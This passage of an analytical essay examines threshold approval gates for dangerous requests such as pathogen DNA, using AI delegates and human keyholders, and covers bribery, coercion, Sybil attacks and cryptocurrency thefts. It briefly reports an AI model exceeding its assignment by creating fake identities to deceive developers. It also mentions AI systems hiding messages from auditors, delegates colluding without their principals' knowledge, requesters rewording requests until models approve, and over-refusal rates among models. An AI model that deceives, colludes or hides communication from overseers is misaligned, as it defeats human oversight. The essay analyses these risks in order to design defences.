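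Choosing delegates by how differently they behave should work better than choosing them by maker. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress into less space. They measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, using a scale where 0 means no more often than chance. The most similar fifth or so of pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086. Careful selection might therefore cut shared mistakes beyond chance by about half, but it wouldn't eliminate them.

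Shared mistakes also weaken the limit on retries. If the requester can download or rent the models that most delegates use, they can privately reword the request until those models approve it, then submit only that version, which counts as one attempt. This private testing would be less reliable if principals had given their delegates different private instructions, which is one advantage of having a separate delegate for each person.

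The panel could also include people. If a worldwide gate handled 100 requests a day with five keyholders each, an average person would get a turn about once every 44,000 years, so the effort of voting is no reason to leave it to delegates. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* similarly argues that people in online organizations should cast their own votes. BeTrueCore, which promotes its own voting system, was responding to Buterin's February 2026 suggestion that personal AI agents vote for their owners. The case for delegates is stronger when a gate handles millions of quick requests, such as permissions for AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often have to set limits in advance.

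Most people know little about viruses, though, and would probably ask their delegates what to think, so a human vote might not add much independence. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared and found no clear effect. But those forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

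### What must the delegates see?

To judge a request for viral DNA, a delegate needs to know what the sequence does, why the scientist wants it, and how the laboratory would contain it. Some of that information is itself dangerous, and some is a trade secret.

Random selection makes this worse. With 100 requests a day and three delegates for each, strangers' delegates would look at sensitive files 109,500 times a year. If 1% of principals would leak or misuse what their delegates saw, there would be about 1,100 leaks or misuses a year. A principal who would approve any request may also be the one who most wants the recipe. SecureDNA hides orders even from its own servers, and this scheme would undo much of that protection.

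One solution is to have a copy of the delegate read the file inside a sealed computer, which would release only a yes or no and then erase everything else. Foresight Institute compares this kind of monitoring to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about the bag.

The same chapter concedes that the main weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a sealed system is leaking. The principal can't check how the delegate reasoned, either. Somebody also has to build the computer, and rivals would need precautions like those for sealed AI chips. Written reasons would make the votes easier to audit, but they would leave much more room for hidden messages than a single yes or no. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which one AI system hid secret information about Microsoft in a remark about clouds, and another AI system understood it.

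For biology, it may be better to divide the decision between two groups, both of which would have to approve. A small group of specialists could examine the sequence and the laboratory. Strangers' delegates could then read a description that left out any details someone could misuse, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. The delegates would depend on the specialists for the facts, so a mistake by the specialists could mislead every delegate at once, but the specialists could no longer approve on their own a project that most people would find insane.

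### For the principal or for everyone?

Most writing about personal AI agents assumes that they serve their owners. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a tireless advocate that acts as a fiduciary, meaning that it must put its owner's interests first. People want that loyalty from an agent that negotiates their rent, but it works badly in a keyholder.

A vaccine project might save 1,000 lives in one country but carry a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 80 million people. The expected number of deaths is eight, so a delegate that cared about everyone would probably approve. A delegate that cared only about a principal on another continent would refuse, because that principal would face a tiny risk and get no benefit. A delegate could also make the more dangerous mistake of approving a project it should refuse, since a principal with a year to live might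 accept a 1% chance of a global catastrophe in return for a 50% chance of a cure.

A keyholder's delegate should therefore answer on behalf of everyone, and its principal's interests should matter only as grounds for exclusion. But somebody has to define what "on behalf of everyone" means. A single detailed standard for all the delegates would give its author much of a sovereign's power and make the delegates more alike. Letting each principal define the common good would make the votes more independent, but some of the definitions would be terrible. It seems a reasonable compromise to give every delegate the same short question, such as whether the expected benefit to the world clearly exceeds the expected harm, and let each principal decide how to weigh the two.

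A principal must also have agreed to let the delegate serve in this way. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on personal assistants. It finds work on which principal an assistant represents and on whether an approval is valid and within scope, but leaves conflicts among several principals mostly to future research. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent should need more confidence in its authority for more serious actions, and that it should ask when it reaches the limit of what its principal has allowed. Approving a pandemic virus is about as serious as an action can be, so under that rule a delegate with only general instructions should usually ask its principal first.

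### Refusals for sale

A keyholder who can block something valuable can demand money for not blocking it. If a vaccine is worth $100 million and all three delegates must agree, each could hold out for most of that sum. In Krier's example of the same problem, a developer needs every homeowner in a neighborhood to agree to an ugly building, and one of them names an absurd price.

He offers several remedies. Each homeowner could privately state the least they would accept, and software would combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so that asking too much only risks losing the deal. Anyone who kept naming huge prices could lose voting weight or pay a fee based on the price they claimed. A group that vetoed a project could be required to compensate everyone who lost out because of the veto.

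These remedies suit buildings much better than pathogens. Money can compensate homeowners for a worse view because the view is theirs to sell. A delegate that takes money to approve a dangerous virus is selling the safety of 8 billion other people, who get nothing. Charging for refusals would also push honest keyholders towards approval, when a wrong approval could kill millions and a wrong refusal usually does far less harm. The gate's rules should ban payment in either direction, though enforcing the ban is a separate problem.

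A lower threshold makes a single refusal less valuable. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three refusals to block a request, so one greedy keyholder can demand almost nothing for approving it. But if each delegate independently has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous request, the chance that it passes rises from one in a million under a 3-of-3 rule to about one in 100,000. Hiding the keyholders' identities until after the vote would also help, because the requester wouldn't know whom to pay.

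People could also use refusals against rivals. A company might pay to delay a competitor's drug, or a government might tell its citizens' delegates to refuse everything from an enemy country. If 30% of delegates had such orders and the rest approved, a 3-of-3 panel would pass 34% of that country's requests, and a 3-of-5 panel would pass 84%.

Some delegates will refuse too many harmless requests without any malice. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. A model's refusal rate on these requests barely predicted how often it complied with harmful ones. The model with the highest refusal rate still complied with 11.7% of harmful requests. If three independent delegates each refused 40.7% of legitimate requests, all three would approve only 21% of them. The gate should therefore test delegates on both kinds of request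 before they serve.

Testing can also catch prejudice. The gate could send a delegate pairs of fake requests that were identical except for the requester's country, and a delegate that repeatedly approved one and refused the other would lose its place in the draw. This test would be hard to run on a human official, who would remember the first request, but an AI delegate can judge each one from a fresh copy. The gate could also hide the requester's name and country after a separate check of their identity and record, although a delegate might guess them from the details.

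## Could keyholders be bribed, recruited or forced?

A gate's rules can ban paying keyholders for their votes, but the buyer and the seller both have good reason to hide the payment, so the ban matters less than how large a bribe a keyholder would demand. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025), which models bribery among people who help run blockchains, assumes that someone takes a bribe only if it exceeds the honest income they would lose plus the penalty they would pay. For someone guarding a pandemic virus, conscience also raises the bribe needed, and some people would refuse any amount.

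### The five cheapest keyholders

A buyer who wants to open a k-of-n gate needs only k keyholders and will choose the cheapest, so the price of a wrongful approval is the sum of the k lowest prices. Suppose nine keyholders run a 5-of-9 gate:

| Keyholder | Price |
|---|---|
| A | $20,000 |
| B | $50,000 |
| C | $80,000 |
| D | $100,000 |
| E | $250,000 |
| F | $400,000 |
| G | $1 million |
| H | $5 million |
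| I | Would never sell |

Bribing the five cheapest keyholders costs $500,000 in total. Replacing H with a second person who would never sell doesn't change the total, but replacing A with such a person raises it to $880,000. Requiring six keyholders instead of five has a similar effect, raising the total to $900,000. If several gates guard the same thing, the buyer can choose the cheapest one.

A keyholder who shares the attacker's cause may help without a bribe. If a group that wanted a pandemic got two of its own members appointed in place of H and I, it would need to bribe only A, B and C, for $150,000.

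*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) points out that a buyer with unlimited money can defeat any system whose participants care only about money by offering each of them slightly more than they earn honestly. A 5-of-9 gate can withstand such a buyer only if at least five keyholders would refuse any sum, since that leaves at most four who could be bribed.

### Paying less than the price

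A buyer may be able to pay less than the sum of the lowest prices. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes an offer that can capture a committee for almost nothing. Suppose the prices in the table reflect only how much each keyholder dislikes the outcome. The buyer promises each keyholder $100 for approving, plus their full price if their approval is decisive.

Keyholder E then reasons that approving the request earns $100 if E's vote doesn't change the outcome, and that the buyer will cover the loss if it does. All the others except keyholder I reason the same way, so eight keyholders approve. Only five approvals were needed, so none of the eight votes was decisive, and the buyer pays $800 in total.

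This works under any rule short of unanimity, but only under strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to see every vote, and the keyholders must believe the promise and care only about the outcome. A keyholder who would feel guilty about approving, even when their vote made no difference, would also want payment for the guilt.

Simpler bribes can also be surprisingly cheap. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) gives the example of a three-member committee in which a proposal needs two votes to pass. Each member would lose between $0 and $1 million if it passed, and only that member knows how much. A buyer who bribes only two members must offer each $1 million to be certain of winning. Offering each of the three about $300,000, or about $890,000 in total, also works, because each member expects the other two to accept and so thinks their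 own vote is less likely to matter.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* uses the same reasoning to explain how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa bribed jurors. According to testimony, he tried to convince them that he had already bought the rest of the jury.

Paying keyholders to agree with one another would give an attacker another way to manipulate them. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a method devised by Andrew Miller. If each keyholder earns $100 for voting with the majority, an attacker can promise $101 to anyone who votes the wrong way, payable only if the wrong side loses. Voting the wrong way then earns $100 instead of nothing if that side wins, and $101 instead of $100 if it loses. Keyholders who care only about money all vote the wrong way, so that side wins and the attacker owes nothing. Buterin notes that some systems with this weakness have survived, perhaps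 because enough of the people running them are altruistic.

### Missile officers who covered for each other

All these offers depend on trust, since no court will enforce a bribe. Repeated dealings can build that trust. Two keyholders who vote together every month can trade favors, and either can punish a broken promise by withholding the next favor. Secrecy also helps them because it hides the arrangement from anyone who might punish them, so they would accept less to take part.

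Careful screening doesn't necessarily prevent this. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) describes cheating among launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana. The officers took three tests a month and needed 90% to pass, but commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. Four officers at the center of a ring shared test material by phone, and investigators found signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

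The cheating investigation eventually implicated 100 officers at a base with roughly 200 launch officers. Reviewers examined 88 cases and upheld 79, including some against officers who had known about the cheating and said nothing. The Air Force discovered the cheating only because investigators looking into illegal drugs searched the phones of three missile officers. According to a general quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, none of the first 34 officers identified had reported it.

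Their superiors may have encouraged the silence. The Observer-Reporter quotes the investigators' finding that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped struggling crew members. The Air Force removed nine of those leaders but punished most of the officers involved less severely. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), 16 officers lost pay and received reprimands, and most of the others received milder administrative penalties.

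The Personnel Reliability Program requires certified people to report on one another, but for two years officers whom the Air Force had already screened failed to report colleagues for sharing test answers. Sharing answers probably felt like helping friends, and most of these officers would presumably have reported a colleague who wanted to start a war. But a keyholder who has covered up something small is easier to blackmail into something worse.

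### Contracts that pay for votes

Software can now replace some of the trust that colluders need. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 Hacking Distributed blog post by Philip Daian and colleagues, gives three reasons why vote buying usually fails in ordinary elections: it is a crime, a voter with a secret ballot can take the money and vote as they please, and the buyer may not pay.

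A *smart contract* can solve the last two problems for a buyer. It is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when someone meets its conditions. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues built three such contracts for bribing the people who run Ethereum (*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, 2025). The buyer deposits money and specifies a message. The contract pays anyone who submits a valid signature on that message, so neither side has to trust the other. Setting up one of the contracts, making an offer and collecting the money cost less than $9 in fees.

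Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that bribes of less than $334 could be enough to replace a recent block of Ethereum transactions, even though participants had deposited about $115 billion as security. By their formula, an attacker with almost no deposit would need to be next in line to propose blocks and to have about 53% of the other participants accept the bribes.

A keyholder's signature on a DNA order is the same kind of proof, so a contract could pay for that too. A bribe can be as small as $334 when each person's part in the corruption seems trivial, and one signature on Ethereum does little visible harm. Someone asked to approve a smallpox genome would presumably want far more.

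Public contracts leave a record, but Daian and colleagues also describe a *dark DAO*, a hidden cartel for buying votes. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is an online group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain.) Members run the buyer's software inside a sealed part of a processor, which proves to the buyer that the software will vote as instructed and to the member that it can't steal their money. Even the founder may not know how many people have joined. The cartel can wait to act until it has enough votes, so failed attempts may leave no trace.

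In 2018 this needed a license from the chipmaker Intel, which was unlikely to grant one for malicious software. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, have since built a working prototype on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that uses the same kind of sealed hardware. They also warn that the risk of widespread bribery grows as control becomes more decentralized. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* compares platforms that already arrange vote buying as an ordinary business, including LobbyFi and Event Horizon.

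Checking that every keyholder is a real, separate person wouldn't prevent bribery, because real people can sell their votes. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) describe how hidden "puppeteers" paid verified people on Idena, a network that tests whether its users are human, and controlled their accounts. The payment may not look like a bribe. Buterin (2019), in *On Collusion*, imagines a cryptocurrency exchange that charges no fees and quietly votes with its customers' coins. A company could offer people free AI delegates and control how the delegates vote. AI delegates might also collude with one another without the knowledge of the people they represent.

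### Catching the seller

A keyholder will want a larger bribe if selling a share carries a real risk of punishment. With ordinary secret sharing, a leaked share is poor evidence because the dealer knows every share and could have leaked it to frame an honest keyholder. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who offers $100 per share and supplies software that disguises the shares, so that nobody can prove who sold them. In the paper's alternative, the dealer and the keyholders compute the shares jointly, so anyone who sells one risks leaving evidence that a judge can check and that the dealer could not have faked.

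This assumes that a court can punish the seller and that investigators can obtain the disguised shares and the buyer's software. Goyal and colleagues suggest that investigators might get them by arresting the buyer, or that the buyer might have been an undercover agent. Their scheme doesn't cover sellers who run a joint calculation with the buyer that reveals the final secret without anyone handing over a share.

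Boneh, Partap and Rotem made tracing much more efficient in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024). They consider keyholders who put their shares up for sale but are too few to open the gate themselves. Hoffmann explains that the buyer gets a box that contains those shares and works once someone adds enough others. The 2024 schemes still assumed that the shares were valid and that the keyholders were honest when they received them. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025), by Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, removed that assumption.

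Tracing can deter keyholders from selling their keys, but it doesn't deter them from taking a bribe to sign one terrible order, because they keep the key and leak nothing that could be traced. Even when a sold key can be traced, the evidence may come too late if the buyer has already released a virus.

Rewards for informing could work earlier. Suppose that in a large pool, one keyholder in ten would sell. To find five sellers, a buyer would have to approach about 50 people, and about 45 would refuse. If each of those 45 had a 10% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody did would be less than 1%, but it would rise to 64% if each had only a 1% chance of reporting. The silence at Malmstrom suggests that 1% may be the more realistic reporting rate unless informing pays well.

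Rewards for informants could come from keyholders' deposits. If each keyholder deposited $100,000, someone who proved that a keyholder had offered to sell their key might receive $50,000 of it. The scheme should keep the rest, or a keyholder and a friend could stage a sale and recover the whole deposit. A program can check whether a leaked key is genuine, but somebody has to judge claims about a private conversation and protect the informant afterwards.

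### Votes that nobody can prove

Another approach is to make bribes less worthwhile. Replacing keyholders regularly breaks up the long relationships in which they trade favors, and drawing them at random for each request keeps a buyer from knowing whom to pay. Random selection protects less if the names are known early, and Ethereum announces its participants' duties at least 6.4 minutes ahead, which is plenty of time for an automatic bribe. Konring works on a design called You Only Speak Once, in which small, randomly chosen committees do the work and each member sends only one message. If members' identities stay secret until they send it, a buyer learns who they are too late to influence them. Rotation needs a large pool of suitable people and an honest draw.

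Keyholders could also vote in a way that they can't prove to anyone. Daian and colleagues trace this idea through research on electronic elections. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra noticed that some systems made it easy to buy or force votes by giving voters a receipt showing how they had voted. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson then showed that removing the receipt was not enough, because an attacker could demand the voter's credentials. In their *coercion-resistant* system, the voter can hand over fake credentials. Votes cast with fake credentials look valid to the attacker, but the system doesn't count them.

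Their design needs either a trusted party to create the voters' keys or a secure procedure for creating them jointly. Daian and colleagues argue that anyone who creates keys alone can do so inside a buyer's sealed software, so the buyer will know the credentials are real.

Buterin suggests a related method, in which keyholders could secretly replace their keys at any time, so a buyer could never be sure that a purchased key still worked. Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) uses this idea for voting on Ethereum. A coordinator processes the encrypted votes and proves that the total is correct, so it can't falsify the result. But a dishonest coordinator could help a buyer by revealing how people voted. Someone could also watch the keyholder vote, as Buterin acknowledges in his example of friends voting together on a couch.

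*MACI and group bribe attacks* describes how a briber can get around unprovable votes by promising every voter money if their side wins. Dal Bó's analysis suggests that this costs much more than the offer that captured the 5-of-9 gate for $800. A briber who can see only the result can't reward decisive votes separately, so they have to compensate enough keyholders in full. Secrecy therefore raises the price back towards the sum of the k lowest individual prices.

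The drawback is that if keyholders can't prove their votes to a buyer, investigators may not be able to prove who approved a catastrophe. But in Dal Bó's model, secret votes can still make bribery more expensive. Suppose a committee of three needs two approvals, and each member would want $100,000 to accept the outcome and would lose another $20,000 if the public blamed them. If votes are secret, the public blames all three, so the buyer has to pay two members $120,000 each, or $240,000 in total. If votes are public, the buyer can promise each member $20,000 for approving, plus $100,000 if their vote is decisive. All three then approve, so no single vote is decisive and the buyer pays only $60,000.

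If blame cost each member $500,000 instead, the buyer would have to pay $1.2 million whether votes were secret or public. Public votes would then be better because they would show whom to remove. Without a sovereign, blame may cost a keyholder very little, which favors secret votes.

A compromise is to keep votes secret at first but allow them to be revealed later. Li and colleagues describe threshold signatures that hide the signers from ordinary observers but let a designated tracer identify them. A separate group could jointly hold the tracer's key and use it only after a disaster. But an attacker could then bribe or threaten that group, and a briber willing to wait could withhold payment until the signers' names were revealed.

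### Threats and kidnapping

Buterin calls a threat a "negative bribe". A threat can cost less than a bribe, because someone whose threat succeeds may not have to pay anything. Threats also work on honest people. A keyholder who would refuse any bribe might still sign to save a child's life.

Criminals have attacked cryptocurrency owners, whose private keys can be worth a lot of money. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland and his wife. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing such keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency before the police freed the couple. Jameson Lopp, a security specialist who keeps a public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners, recorded dozens in 2025.

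A threshold makes coercion harder. To open a 5-of-9 gate, an attacker must control five keyholders at the same time, probably in different places, without anyone raising the alarm.

A delay makes coercion harder still. Suppose the gate waits three days after the fifth approval, and keyholders can withdraw their approval in the meantime. The attacker then has to hold all five people until the delay ends. If each disappearance had an independent 20% chance of being noticed each day, the chance that all five would go unnoticed for three days would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, compared with 51% for a single keyholder. However, every legitimate request would also have to wait three days, which might be unacceptable during an outbreak.

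Delays also make *duress signals* more useful. A duress signal is a second password that seems to work normally but secretly warns others that someone is forcing the keyholder to act. If the gate normally opened at once, an attacker would quickly discover that the password was false and might hurt the hostage. If every request is followed by a three-day wait, the gate can show the usual message while rescuers use that time to act. The signal must look exactly like a real approval, and somebody has to respond to it. An attacker who knows about duress passwords may also threaten to kill the hostage if the gate stays closed.

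Hiding the keyholders' identities would make them harder to threaten. However, somebody has to keep the list of names, and that list becomes a target. Secret keyholders are also harder for the public to hold to account, and fewer people would realize what was happening if one of them disappeared.

Attackers can also use threats to keep a gate closed, as Serb forces did with hostages in Bosnia. If any keyholder can cancel an approval during the delay, threatening one of them is enough to block it. Requiring two or three cancellations would make the gate harder to obstruct, but a lone keyholder who realized that something was wrong could no longer stop the approval.

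### Orders from a government

A government can pressure keyholders openly, and for much longer than a kidnapper can. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities order people to hand over encryption keys and sometimes to keep the order secret. Refusing is punishable by up to five years in prison in a national security case. The Act exempts keys used only for signatures, which would protect many keyholders, but Parliament could remove the exemption. Governments that care less about the law could threaten a keyholder's family.

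The obvious defense against government coercion is to spread keyholders across countries. In a k-of-n gate, a government that can compel k keyholders can open the gate, and one that can compel n − k + 1 can keep it closed, so each country should have fewer keyholders than the smaller of these numbers. For a 5-of-9 gate, both numbers are five, so no country should have more than four. A 7-of-9 gate is harder to open, but three keyholders can block it, so the limit falls to two. Close allies should count as one country, since they might act together.

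A keyholder's address is only a rough guide to who can compel them. Someone living in Switzerland may have parents in China, savings in New York and an employer in London. A government can also seize the gate itself if the gate is on its territory. The internet's root keyholders are spread around the world, but the devices that contain the root key are all in the United States.

Spreading keyholders across countries also makes bribery harder to punish. Traceable shares deter selling only if some court can prosecute the seller, and a government that secretly wants the gate open may protect its own keyholder from prosecution. Putting all nine keyholders under one strict legal system would solve that problem but give one government the power to force all nine to sign.

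## Could agreement be forged or obtained by deception?

An attacker who can't bribe or intimidate enough keyholders may still be able to fake their agreement. They could break the mathematics behind digital signatures, steal keyholders' keys, invent keyholders, or trick real ones into approving something they misunderstand. In the largest cryptocurrency thefts, the thieves stole keys or gave false information to the people and computers that used them, rather than breaking the mathematics.

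### Nine validators and one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. In 2022, moving money out of it required approval from five of nine *validators*, computers that each had a signing key. On March 23, thieves produced the required approvals for two withdrawals. The FinTech Lab at the National University of Singapore puts the loss at $620 million.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the thieves tricked a Sky Mavis employee online and used that person's access to reach all four validators run by the company, which had created the game. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organization connected with the game. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission.

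Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore supply all five required signatures. By Wu and colleagues' method of counting, these were a single approval. An outsider reading the list of validators would not have known this, and even someone who knew that Sky Mavis ran four of them could easily have missed the forgotten permission.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would raise the threshold to eight of nine and add validators. With a threshold of eight, the thieves would have needed three more signatures. But any two validators could then block every withdrawal, so Sky Mavis, which ran four, could do so alone.

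A higher threshold doesn't help if the whole key leaks. In 2026 someone took $12 million from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, using a valid signature that should have required 100 of its 150 validators. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the service replaces the key every three days and gives each validator only a share of it. Chainflip says it knows how the key was exposed but has not published an explanation. Because a threshold signature doesn't show who signed, outsiders can't rule out that 100 validators conspired, though a fault that exposed the key seems far more likely.

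### Real signatures on the wrong order

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, without stealing its signers' keys. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The signers approved this one, but their screens showed something different from what they were signing.

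Bybit's signers viewed and approved transfers through a web page run by another company, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the thieves deceived one of Safe's developers, got into the company's systems through his computer, and altered the page. The transaction the signers approved changed the wallet's software and gave the thieves control of it. The FBI blamed North Korea, as it had for the Ronin theft.

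Ten signers would have been little better than three, because all ten would have looked at the same false page, a common-cause failure. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting any one display, the chance of fooling three signers who share a display is also 5%. If they use separate displays and the chances are independent, the chance of fooling all three falls to one in 8,000.

Attackers can also fake the other people involved. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described how an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, had received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video meeting where the officer and several colleagues were all AI-generated fakes. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about $25 million in total.

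The meeting imitated the agreement that a two-person rule requires. The employee had doubts when one person asked for the money, but dropped them when several people seemed to agree. Keyholders who discuss a request on a video call could make the same mistake, even if the gate itself counts only signatures. They can protect themselves by calling a colleague back on a number they already had.

#### The Binance theft

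The largest case of 2026 involved no human signers. On October 29, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) calls it the largest recorded theft of anything.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorized withdrawals, and reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. Binance's own systems had signed the transfers. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the company later traced the theft to an intrusion lasting months, in which a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the engineers' devices.

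These were wallets that exchanges keep to pay customers immediately, without asking a person. The incident was not a failure of a k-of-n rule, but AI delegates acting as keyholders could have the same weakness, since they would also sign at any hour whenever an order looked right. An attacker who had learned which orders looked right to them could collect many approvals before any person noticed.

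Binance said about $3 billion of the stolen money had been frozen. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) credits the companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. Each company had kept the power to freeze its coins, which made it a small sovereign over its own currency. Donnelly estimates that the thieves still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. A stolen virus would be like those assets, because no issuer could disable it.

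### One person posing as thousands

If a scheme lets new keyholders join, an attacker may be able to create fake ones. In 2024 a software engineer, Andres Freund, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added it after gaining partial control of the project through more than two years of useful contributions. Several other accounts, probably fake, had urged the original maintainer to accept more help. AI could make this kind of deception much easier. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that an OpenAI model went beyond its assignment and created fake identities to deceive the developers of simulated projects.

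Computer scientists call it a *Sybil attack* when one party poses as many so as to be counted several times. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, considers a network whose members know one another only through messages, with no trusted authority to vouch for anyone. Members could still test one another by demanding work that ties up resources, such as solving a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. If two identities solve their puzzles in the same minute, they probably have two computers.

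Douceur found three problems with this:

- Someone with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise one computer can take it again and again under different names.
- Letting existing members vouch for new ones makes things worse. If three members' word is enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three fake members in can admit as many more as they like.

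In "The Sybil Attack" (2002), John Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. Resources are now extremely unequal, since one company's data center can do the work of millions of phones.

Fake identities would ruin a scheme that draws its keyholders at random from everyone in the world. If an attacker could register 8 billion fake people alongside the 8 billion real ones, one in eight three-person panels would consist entirely of fakes. Fake identities matter much less for a gate with nine permanent keyholders, who can all meet in person.

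#### What could replace an authority?

*Proof of personhood* is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. One company, World, scans people's irises with a special camera. Extra computing power doesn't help an attacker register more accounts this way, because each account requires a different person's irises. But other people have to trust whoever makes and operates the cameras, since a corrupt operator could register irises that don't exist. Similarly, a government can issue passports to people it has invented, as intelligence agencies do for their spies, so rival states would be unwise to rely on one another's identity records.

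Another approach is to make everyone prove at the same moment that they are separate people, which addresses Douceur's point about timing. Idena, the network on which hidden "puppeteers" paid people for control of their accounts, asks all its users to solve puzzles simultaneously. The puzzles have to be easy for people and hard for AI, and fewer and fewer puzzles are both. People could instead gather in person in many towns at the same hour, but each town would need organizers whom everyone else trusted to count honestly.

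*Hardware attestation* uses devices in place of people. The manufacturer puts a unique key in each device, which the device uses to prove that it is genuine. An attacker can still buy many devices. At $100 each, a million identities would cost $100 million, which many governments could afford. The manufacturer could also create extra keys for devices that don't exist, so the manufacturer becomes the root of trust.

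Webs of acquaintance rely on people to vouch for those they know. Some designs try to limit the damage from false vouching by looking at the pattern of connections. An attacker can easily connect a million fake accounts to one another but finds it harder to persuade real people to vouch for them, so a large group with few links to everyone else looks suspicious. AI weakens this defense because it can befriend thousands of people at once. Somebody also has to decide which people the web starts from and how many people must vouch for each new member.

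Each substitute therefore brings back some kind of authority, whether a camera company, a government, a chipmaker or the founders of a web, but the damage any one of them can do is easier to limit. If each of a panel's three seats must go to someone from a different, independently run register, a corrupt register can fill only one seat with a fake. As with the limit of one delegate per country, this works only if the registers aren't secretly cooperating.

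### How safe is the mathematics?

The quantum threat to FROST applies to most signatures in use today. Nobody has announced a quantum computer large enough to break them, but Anthropic writes that the time until one exists is shrinking. An attacker with such a computer would gain little by breaking the signature on an order the gate had already acted on, but could forge new orders to any gate that still accepted that type of signature. A DNA synthesizer bought this year might still be running in 15 years, so its gate needs a way to switch to another type.

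In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for *post-quantum* signatures, replacements meant to resist quantum computers. The main one, ML-DSA, is hard to turn into a threshold signature. FROST's signers can simply add up their partial results, but an ML-DSA signer has to discard any result that might reveal something about the private key and try again. A group can't easily do this without its members showing one another results that should have stayed hidden.

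Researchers have found ways around the difficulty, but most have drawbacks. Threshold Raccoon, which del Pino, Katsumata and colleagues published in 2024, allows up to 1,024 signers. But its signatures are about 13 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519, and a gate built for ML-DSA would not accept them. A small group can avoid the problem by using a multisignature made of ordinary ML-DSA signatures.

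#### Attacks found by AI

The mathematics behind newer signature schemes has had less scrutiny, and researchers are now using AI to test it. HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

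For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. No real system was at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's post-quantum program, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

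The same model also found a way to weaken a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. It produced the idea in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the attack worked. If AI keeps finding attacks faster than people can check them, a gate's operators may have to decide whether to replace its signatures before they know whether an attack works. They could make that decision less urgent by requiring every keyholder to sign each order with two unrelated signature schemes, because an attacker would have to break both.

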